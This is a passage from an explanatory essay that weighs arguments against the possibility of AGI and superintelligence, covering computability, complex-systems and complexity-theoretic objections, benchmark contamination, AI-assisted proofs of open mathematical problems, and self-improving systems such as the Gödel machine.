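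The main evidence for the thesis is that nobody has found an exception, but an exception would be hard to recognise. If a company sold a box that it claimed could solve the halting problem, a customer could confirm any correct "stops" verdict by running the program until it stopped, but could not in general confirm a "never stops" verdict. To believe in the box, we would need a well-tested physical theory that explained how it worked, and we have no such theory.

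Even if some physical process exceeded what algorithms can do, that alone would not set people apart from machines. Brains would have had to evolve to use the process, and engineers might then build machines that use it too. Such machines would still be artificial, even though they would not be algorithms. They would also have limits. Ord and Kieu show that no consistent type of machine, however powerful, can compute its own diagonal function.

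### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for a different reason. They made the case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in October 2026. They are strict materialists, and their argument does not depend on uncomputable physics. They argue that we cannot come to know the dynamics of complex systems well enough. They say they do not claim "that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known".

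Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate mathematical model of it. The brain and its surroundings are complex systems: they evolve, exchange energy with their environment, and have no fixed set of possible states. The processes they generate are also non-ergodic. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if the quantity's average over one long run equals its average across many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round.

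| | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player who wins half the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After 2 rounds | 110.25 | 90 |
| After 100 rounds | about 13,150 | about 0.52 |

A few very lucky players hold almost all the money. After 100 rounds only about 14% of players are ahead at all.

This matters for machine learning because its usual guarantees assume that past and future data come from the same probability distribution. A model that forecast restaurant bookings well in 2019 was of little use in April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour always shifts in this way, so no sample of it is ever adequate.

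They also don't think that simulating a brain would solve the problem. A simulation would require the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that affect them, which nobody can measure. They make a similar point about the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them, and it assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate.

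These difficulties are real, and they don't depend on people having mysterious powers. But Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. We know everything about the gamble, and a short program can work out how to play it well. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, and typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are not like this simple case. Their argument therefore depends on their claim that real systems lack patterns stable enough to learn. That claim is empirical, and the answer may differ between tasks.

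William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support only the first. They compare their result to the unsolvability of the halting problem but offer no comparable proof. They rely partly on the authority of physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who did not expect the necessary revolution in mathematics.

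Rapaport mainly objects that AGI does not need to emulate the brain perfectly. Human abilities vary, and an AI only has to perform within their range, errors included. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers lack it too, and that self-driving cars should be judged by whether they reduce the total number of serious accidents. He adds that every useful model leaves things out, and that an animal that tried to take in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act.

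The 2026 restatement only partly meets this objection. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models, including language models, can work well, but deny that anyone can model the brain's cognitive abilities as a whole. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path through an unpredictable world and could not forecast that world. Both limits apply to every person too, and a machine that coped with events as well as the person it simulated would already have human-level intelligence.

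They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such unpredictable processes without preparation. The human brain, a physical system, does this by their own account. Evolution produced the brain without a model of it, so the ability can arise without one. The difficulty of modelling a brain therefore does not settle whether training can produce the ability too, which depends on the training methods.

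Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of text that are not in their training data. They distrust high benchmark scores, which they attribute largely to test material in that data. The proofs of open problems that AI systems found in 2026 are evidence against their prediction, since nobody had written those proofs before.

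## Can an algorithm produce anything new?

Some critics of AI hold that an algorithm can only work out the consequences of what it already contains. If they are right, a program might rearrange known mathematics but could never add to it. In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) offer a formal proof of this claim and conclude that no algorithm can be an AGI.

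They define AGI as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities in that field". They borrow this definition from earlier work because they think it best captures what the leading AI developers mean. Their theorem is that an algorithm can show a functional capability only if that capability was "already present" in it at the start. They conclude that no AI model can be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport, though they accept that a model can show capabilities it already has, and combinations and permutations of them.

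### What "already present" could mean

In the definition, a capability is new if nobody in the field had it before, but in the theorem it is new if the algorithm did not contain it. A program can contain something from the start that nobody knows, not even its author. For example, a few lines of code determine every digit of π, but nobody knew the trillionth digit until someone ran such a program for long enough. So even if the theorem is true, an algorithm might still give a field something it lacked.

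The theorem's strength depends on what counts as present. If a capability is present whenever the program would display it on some possible input, the theorem is true by definition and rules out very little. A universal machine can run any program written on its tape, so by this definition it already contains every computable capability, including perfect chess and, if it is computable, human-level intelligence.

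If instead a capability is present only when the program can display it before receiving any data, the theorem is false. Through training, a neural network can become able to tell a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 8, which it could not do before. Replying that the ability to *learn* the difference was there all along goes back to the first meaning.

Allowing combinations causes a further problem. Engineers can build any digital circuit from a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. No single gate can add two binary digits, but five wired correctly can, and enough of them make a processor. Every program on the processor is a combination of its basic operations. If those operations count as existing capabilities, then "combinations and permutations" covers everything computable.

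Computation adds almost nothing new as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. A program that takes no input and prints a single text is itself a description of that text, so the text's complexity cannot be much greater than the program's length. Deduction also adds almost nothing by this measure, since the axioms and rules of a formal system, which may fit on one page, determine all of its theorems. Mathematicians still count the proof of an old conjecture as a discovery because they did not know which of the possible texts was a proof, and finding out can take centuries.

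### Can a program refer to itself?

Keller reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* he distinguishes a "generative dimension", where an algorithm exploits regularities within its reach, from a "creative dimension", where a system goes beyond any given algorithm. He thinks conventional AI moves only along the first. An algorithm would have to apply the "diagonal plus one" recipe to itself to move along the second. Keller follows Ammon in holding that this is impossible because no algorithm can generate a reference to itself as a whole, and he infers that "an algorithm cannot develop".

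But programs can refer to themselves as a whole. Stephen Kleene proved this in 1938 in what logicians now call the recursion theorem. Whatever computation we want to perform on a program's text, we can write a program that performs it on its own text. An instruction in English shows the trick:

> Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

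Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The general proof works the same way. Let g(p, x) be any computation that uses a program's text *p* and an input *x*.

1. For any program *t* that takes two inputs, let s(t) be the program that runs *t* with the text of *t* as its first input. Given *x*, s(t) therefore computes t(t, x). An algorithm can write s(t) by pasting the text of *t* into a fixed template.
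2. Let *q* be the program that takes *t* and *x* and computes g(s(t), x).
3. Let *e* be s(q). Given *x*, *e* computes q(q, x), which is g(s(q), x), which is g(e, x).

So *e* does to its own complete text whatever *g* specifies. Programmers rely on a more ordinary form of self-reference when they write a compiler in the language it translates and then run it on its own source code.

A program can apply the diagonal recipe to itself. By the recursion theorem, the program that lists the earlier functions, beginning with *n*, *n*², 7 and 2ⁿ, can use its own text to write a program D, which takes the diagonal of the whole list and adds one. The listing program can then print D in fifth place.

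| Input | What D has to run | Output of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P₁ on 1 | 2 |
| 2 | P₂ on 2 | 5 |
| 3 | P₃ on 3 | 8 |
| 4 | P₄ on 4 | 17 |
| 5 | D on 5 | None, because D never stops |

To find its output for 5, D must first find its output for 5 and then add one. It starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and so on forever. D is therefore not total and should not be on the list. The listing theorem still holds, but Ammon's explanation of it is wrong. The program has its own full text, and the attempt fails because the computation never halts.

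If the list contains only total functions, a person or a second program working from outside the list can compute the function it lacks. In *Informal Concepts in Machines*, Ammon (2010) describes the recipe as an effective procedure, meaning an algorithm, and concludes that machines exist that go beyond any given list of this kind. He calls these machines creative and argues that any intelligent machine should be creative. He denies that any one Turing machine or formal system, given in advance, sets their limits.

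Keller grants in a note that creativity in Ammon's sense is "unformalizable by definition". By that definition, no algorithm is creative, whatever it produces, so no discovery by an AI system could count as evidence that the system is creative.

### What new data adds

Keller also writes that what an algorithm can compute is "fixed once and for all". This is true of the rule that links its inputs to its outputs, but the outputs depend on the inputs. A one-line program that copies its input can output any text, including texts far more complex than the program. A program that predicts tides from measurements can produce a timetable for Hamburg harbour that nobody could have derived from the code alone, because the code contains nothing about Hamburg.

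Ammon makes this kind of exchange with the environment central to his creative systems, but it also happens whenever a learning program updates its settings on new data, or an AI agent runs an experiment and changes its plan based on the result. The program that receives the data may be short and may never change.

A learner still has blind spots after receiving new data, though, because Keller's argument covers every set of training data it could receive. An algorithm can thus output much that its initial code alone would not and still be incomplete.

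### Open problems that AI settled in autumn 2026

*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) distinguishes output that people judge novel or valuable from the simulation of a creative process. It reserves the term "genuine machine creativity" for something stronger, which includes changing the conditions under which new ideas can arise. Mathematics is a good place to test whether a machine can produce novel or valuable output, since specialists know which questions are open and a computer can check the answers.

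The checking usually happens in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the rules. Three results from autumn 2026 have proofs in Lean, but people contributed to them in different ways.

**The local smoothing conjecture.** Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this in two dimensions in 2019. According to the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, an OpenAI model produced a proof for all dimensions on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. The model's key step was to construct an auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles two other well-known conjectures in every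 dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

A rotation of ordinary space moves almost every line through the centre but keeps its axis in place. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar always happens in a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that physicists use for quantum mechanics. More exactly, it asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Anthropic published a counterexample on 2 December 2026, so the answer is no.

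Anthropic credits its claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem to an internal Claude research model, and says its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three checking programs. The auditors also traced the definitions in the formal statement to make sure it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so an error in those definitions would have made an old result look like a breakthrough.

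**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that would limit how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Up to one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting primes up to a given number never grows much faster than that number's square root. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude".

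The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on the basis of four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
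- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, which makes an undetected bug in Lean's own kernel an unlikely explanation.

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper because written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

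### How much of this was the algorithm's work?

The Riemann proof is the most famous of the three, but it is weaker evidence of what an algorithm can do by itself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Keller accepts that a conventional AI and the people directing it may be generally intelligent in combination, so he could credit the novelty to Alpöge.

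That answer is less convincing for other results. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, as summarised by Torres, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a similar division of labour, in which staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions while AI generated the mathematical arguments.

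Not every result required a system built for mathematics. An earlier success in 2026 was on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents in the work on September's Navier–Stokes result.

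In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one exception, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions.

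A sceptic might still say the models only recombine what people wrote, and there is some evidence for that. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says she and her colleagues recognised "very similar ideas in the literature" that the AI had not credited. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

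Human proofs draw on earlier work too, and Wood's complaint is partly about conduct, since a person who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of malpractice. The recombination reply doesn't help Mappouras and Rossides either. If the proof of local smoothing is a combination of existing capabilities, then an algorithm can settle a question that had been open for 35 years without contradicting their theorem. If the proof is more than a combination, the theorem is false. Either way, no one can use the theorem to predict which problems AI will fail to solve.

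### The objection from contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores on standard tests are weak evidence of ability, because the test material has often leaked into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model has to fix each problem, and a fix succeeds if it passes the project's own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, the best models scored close to 80%.

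In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this subset. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that is not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test.

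Leaked solutions inflate a score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, so leakage explains only part of the gap. They also write that bad benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but do not show that machines cannot have it.

An open problem is a better test in this respect. No model could have memorised a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions, because nobody had one, though training data may have contained useful ideas, as Wood's observation suggests. The grading is also harder to fool. Length, confident wording and impressive citations can all sway the AI judges that developers use to mark some benchmarks, but they don't affect whether a Lean kernel accepts a proof.

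Companies choose which proofs to announce, so a list of solved problems does not show how many others the same system tried and failed to solve, whereas a benchmark score includes the failures. The published proofs therefore show that AI systems can do original mathematics, but not how reliably they do it.

Mathematics is also unusually stable. The primes are the same today as when Riemann studied them in 1859, and a proof remains valid when circumstances change. Landgrebe and Smith's central argument concerns environments that keep changing, such as a conversation or an economy. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against their forecast about text absent from the training data, but much weaker evidence about how machines will perform in changing environments.

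### Why the theorems still stand

The new proofs refute the forecast that algorithms cannot do original mathematics, but they do not conflict with any theorem of computability theory. The theorems rule out an algorithm that decides *every* statement of arithmetic. Neither Claude nor any OpenAI model does that, and each of the new proofs settles only a particular question.

The results do undermine Keller's inference from human mathematics that people have abilities no algorithm has. By the same reasoning, the model that solved the invariant subspace problem would also have abilities no algorithm has, even though it is an algorithm.

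## Does the limit rule out superintelligence?

In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, Keller gives four reasons why even an AGI that was more than an algorithm would not lead to superintelligence: creative thinking produces errors, it is slow, many AGIs working together would misunderstand one another, and an AGI would have no advantage over human programmers with equally powerful computers. These limits count against superintelligence only if they hold machines back more than people.

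### Errors and slow search

Keller holds that nothing can guarantee a creative step is correct, much as Turing said that an intelligent machine cannot be infallible. But human experts make mistakes too, and a superintelligence would only have to make fewer or catch more of them. Keller grants in a note that conventional AI also makes errors, and that no general method guarantees a program is correct, whoever wrote it.

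Unreliable ideas matter less when they are quick to check. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a system's attempted proofs is right, the attempts are independent, and a proof checker rejects all the wrong ones. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Nobody can check a pension reform that way, because its effects take decades to appear. Errors would therefore restrict a superintelligence more in some fields than in others, as they do people.

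Keller argues that algorithms are fast because they exploit known regularities, which reduce the number of possibilities to search. In a creative step, the system departs from those regularities, and the possibilities become too numerous for any computer to handle. The system therefore has to work with a few pieces of information at a time, as human consciousness does. Keller concludes that general intelligence is "slow in principle".

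That phrase doesn't specify how fast the machine is relative to a person. A machine that carried out the same search a million times faster would finish a year's work in 32 seconds. Keller is right that speed alone doesn't overcome a combinatorial explosion. If every extra choice doubles the number of possibilities, a million-fold speedup lets the machine handle only about 20 more choices than a person could in the same time. But the person's search is limited by the same explosion.

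Creative search probably also has structure to exploit. A proof of 200 characters, in an alphabet of 50 symbols, is one of about 10³⁴⁰ possible strings. Nobody could find it by unguided search, so mathematicians must be guided by something, such as analogies with earlier proofs. An analogy can mislead in a new field, but it can be useful without a guarantee that it will work. Genewein and colleagues similarly attribute breakthroughs in AI to more efficient search, since brute force fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Machines can learn such guides too, unless human guidance is beyond any algorithm, which again assumes the Creativity Hypothesis.

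The narrow focus of attention has a similar explanation. Seven items can form 127 groups, while 40 can form more than a trillion, which is a good reason to consider only a few items together. But the best number may not be the human one, and a machine might be able to examine many small groups in parallel.

### Cooperation and the programmers

Running many AGIs in parallel might make up for the slowness of each. Keller replies that they would have to negotiate a common language, which would be vague and open to misunderstanding like any natural language. An exact language would confine them to what it could express and so make them behave like algorithms.

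People already cooperate in vague languages, some in organisations with hundreds of thousands of members. They also switch to exact notation when they need it, as in engineering drawings and computer code, without giving up ordinary speech. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies of an AI can also directly share the signals they learn from, such as averaged updates to their network's settings, without putting them into words. They add that watching another agent's experience is not always enough to learn to make decisions, and that how to organise large groups of AIs remains an open question.

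Keller could object that his AGI would depend on a physical process outside the program's control. It may be impossible to copy that process exactly, which would remove some of the advantages of being digital. But this objection applies only to his kind of AGI. A conventional program that outperformed large groups of experts at virtually everything would be a superintelligence by the definition Genewein and colleagues use, even if Keller declined to call it generally intelligent.

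Keller's comparison with programmers gives the human team the same computing power as the AGI and lets them run any software, including conventional AI. If the team may also run the AGI itself, it can always match the AGI by passing on its answers, just as a beginner can match a chess engine by copying its moves, however weak the beginner's own play. If the team may not run the AGI, the result depends on how quickly and how well each side takes the creative steps, and Keller gives no reason why the two sides should be equal at this. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010. They also expect a superintelligence to finish the experts' work at least ten times faster.

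### What grows with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that increase with computing power:

- They can take in and produce information faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, either by running each step more quickly or by running more steps in parallel.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
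- They can move to a better computer, perhaps while still running.
- People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience at high bandwidth.

Faster computers also help people, but they don't improve a person's own reading speed or memory. People may still have some advantages over machines. Brains may use analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also mention Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this bottleneck may not learn to form them.

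One estimate of how quickly computing power might grow multiplies three yearly trends: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms make each computation about three times as useful. The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. Even if spending stopped growing, the projected cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. These are extrapolations, and any of the trends could slow down.

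More computing power would not make a system all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues set out six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals, and the energy and space that computation needs | No message reaches Mars in less than about three minutes |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough | A five-year drug trial takes five years |
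| Physical manipulation | What anyone can build, how fast and at what cost | A power station needs materials and construction time |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control when measurements are incomplete or imprecise | Small errors in today's measurements spoil a long-range weather forecast |
| Complexity | Problems that need too much time or memory | Finding the best of a vast number of timetables |
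| Logic | Questions that no algorithm or formal system settles in every case | The halting problem |

All of these limits apply to people too, but some would still slow a superintelligence considerably. If a research project takes six years of thinking followed by four years of experiments, making the thinking 1,000 times faster shortens the project from ten years to just over four.

The limits also do not easily show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The halting theorem, for instance, has no obvious bearing on whether a drug can repair an ageing heart.

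### Problems that take too long

A stronger argument against superintelligence replaces computability with computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs as its inputs grow. Computability theory ignores time and memory limits, which every real machine has.

In the travelling salesman problem, a driver wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. An algorithm can solve it by measuring every possible trip. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster method that builds long routes from the best short ones and needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

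| Cities | Possible round trips | Steps for the cleverer method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ |

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of length n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. They call a problem NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture called P ≠ NP.

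Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. For a problem of this size, the formula in the table gives a number of steps nearly 26,000 digits long. Their program needed about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

The formula describes the worst case, the hardest input of each size. P ≠ NP would imply that every fast method fails on some inputs, but not that it fails on the ones people care about. Chip layouts and road maps have structure that a program can use to discard nearly all routes without measuring them. A delivery company can also accept a route that is 2% too long, which is usually much easier to find than the shortest one.

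Some problems seem hard even in typical cases, and modern ciphers depend on this. A superintelligence might be no better than anyone else at breaking a well-designed cipher, but it could still be far better at engineering, persuasion or medicine.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply complexity theory to AGI itself. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program that behaves like a person. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. Her program *A* may be at most *K* bits long and has to meet this condition:

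Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains those that a human might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if five of 100 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With *n* = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, the program has to succeed 5.1% of the time.

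Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier for Dr Ingenia in several other ways. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any present or future learning method, and an adequate program definitely exists. She doesn't even have to find one reliably, only with a probability that is not negligible. They nonetheless prove that no polynomial-time method solves the problem, assuming that NP-hard problems are intractable. The proof goes as follows:

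1. Take a collection of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. Someone promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is NP-hard.
2. Suppose that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem exists. Give it the labelled inputs, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
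3. Test the resulting programs on new examples. If one clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does after many attempts, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. The fast method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that may look human but makes errors in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to individual abilities such as language and perception, and argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece.

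The problem is in step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out that D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's labelled inputs, in which case step 3 gives no information about those inputs. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

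Guerzhoy tests the argument on a much easier task, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. If this task replaced "human behaviour" in the proof, the mathematics would not change, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too. But a simple program can learn it from a modest number of examples.

Human behaviour also has structure that a learner can use. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that suit some kinds of neural network particularly well. A distribution based on a cryptographic code might be unlearnable, but nobody has shown that ordinary behaviour is like that.

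The proof might be repaired by noting that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results are hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people do this with pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the training data include the intermediate steps or a program for the same calculation, and without them the task may be too artificial to matter. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

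The claim about exponentially many errors is also weaker than it sounds, because a system that was right in 99.9999% of the situations describable in 100 bits would still be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them. A superintelligence would not have to behave like a person, either. A chess program can beat every human player by choosing moves that none of them would have considered.

### A conjecture that fell in 2026

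The halting theorem needs no unproved assumption, but most claims that a practical problem is intractable rest on conjectures. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is conditional in this way, because nobody has proved P ≠ NP. In October 2026, AI systems refuted a more specific conjecture on which researchers had based hundreds of results.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3SAT. The problem is to choose "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true." Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm can solve the problem in 2^(εn) steps.

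Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic need at most

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. As *n* grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε. It does so extremely slowly. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13n for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

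According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), most results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) need only slight changes if it is replaced with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed SH in 1990, and the new algorithms do not refute it. SH rules out solving satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for inputs of length *L* and any ε > 0. For the travelling salesman problem with *n* points on a plane, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. SH still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, for example.

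The new algorithms are also useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier ones. For lists with as many conditions as variables, the original version needed about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions, and Majdoddin's improvements reduced this to about 2⁴²⁰. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3SAT in general, even the improved version would need the number of variables to be roughly 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. OpenAI's method needs even larger problems to overtake the earlier ones.

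So AI overturned a widely used assumption about what computers cannot do efficiently, but this gave it no practical ability to solve these problems. Arguments based on such conjectures deserve less confidence than those based on the halting theorem. The result doesn't show that Dr Ingenia's task is tractable, though, since the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time and leave P ≠ NP open.

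### Self-improvement without proof

Many forecasts of superintelligence involve AI systems that improve themselves or design better successors. Majumdar argues that such a process is ill-posed if the system has to certify that it, or its successor, is an AGI. Whether a program is an AGI depends on its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide this for every program.

A system that improves itself does not need to assess every program. It can write its successor to be easier to check, and it can discard any candidate it cannot assess. If it has a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit for each, it can run the candidate on all of them. If the list is too long, a random sample is often enough. A candidate that succeeds on 96% of 10,000 randomly chosen tasks very probably meets a 95% standard for that range of tasks, although no sample can settle every borderline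 case. Many forms of self-improvement require only that an agent improve its measured performance on tasks it has observed, and Majumdar accepts that this is possible.

Two designs show the difference between proving and testing. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003. It starts with a program for solving problems, a measure of success, and axioms that describe its own code, its hardware and the information it has about its environment. Part of the program searches for a proof that a particular change to the machine's code would bring more expected success than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

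If the axioms are true, every change is an improvement by the machine's own measure. But the machine makes no change whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements about its code may be unprovable from its axioms. The practical difficulty is much greater, because hardly anyone can prove that a change to a large program will make it more useful in a world of unpredictable people.

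Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune replaced the proofs with tests in their 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. Starting from a single agent, it repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring.
2. The parent looks at records of its failures and changes its own code.
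3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works as a code editor, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

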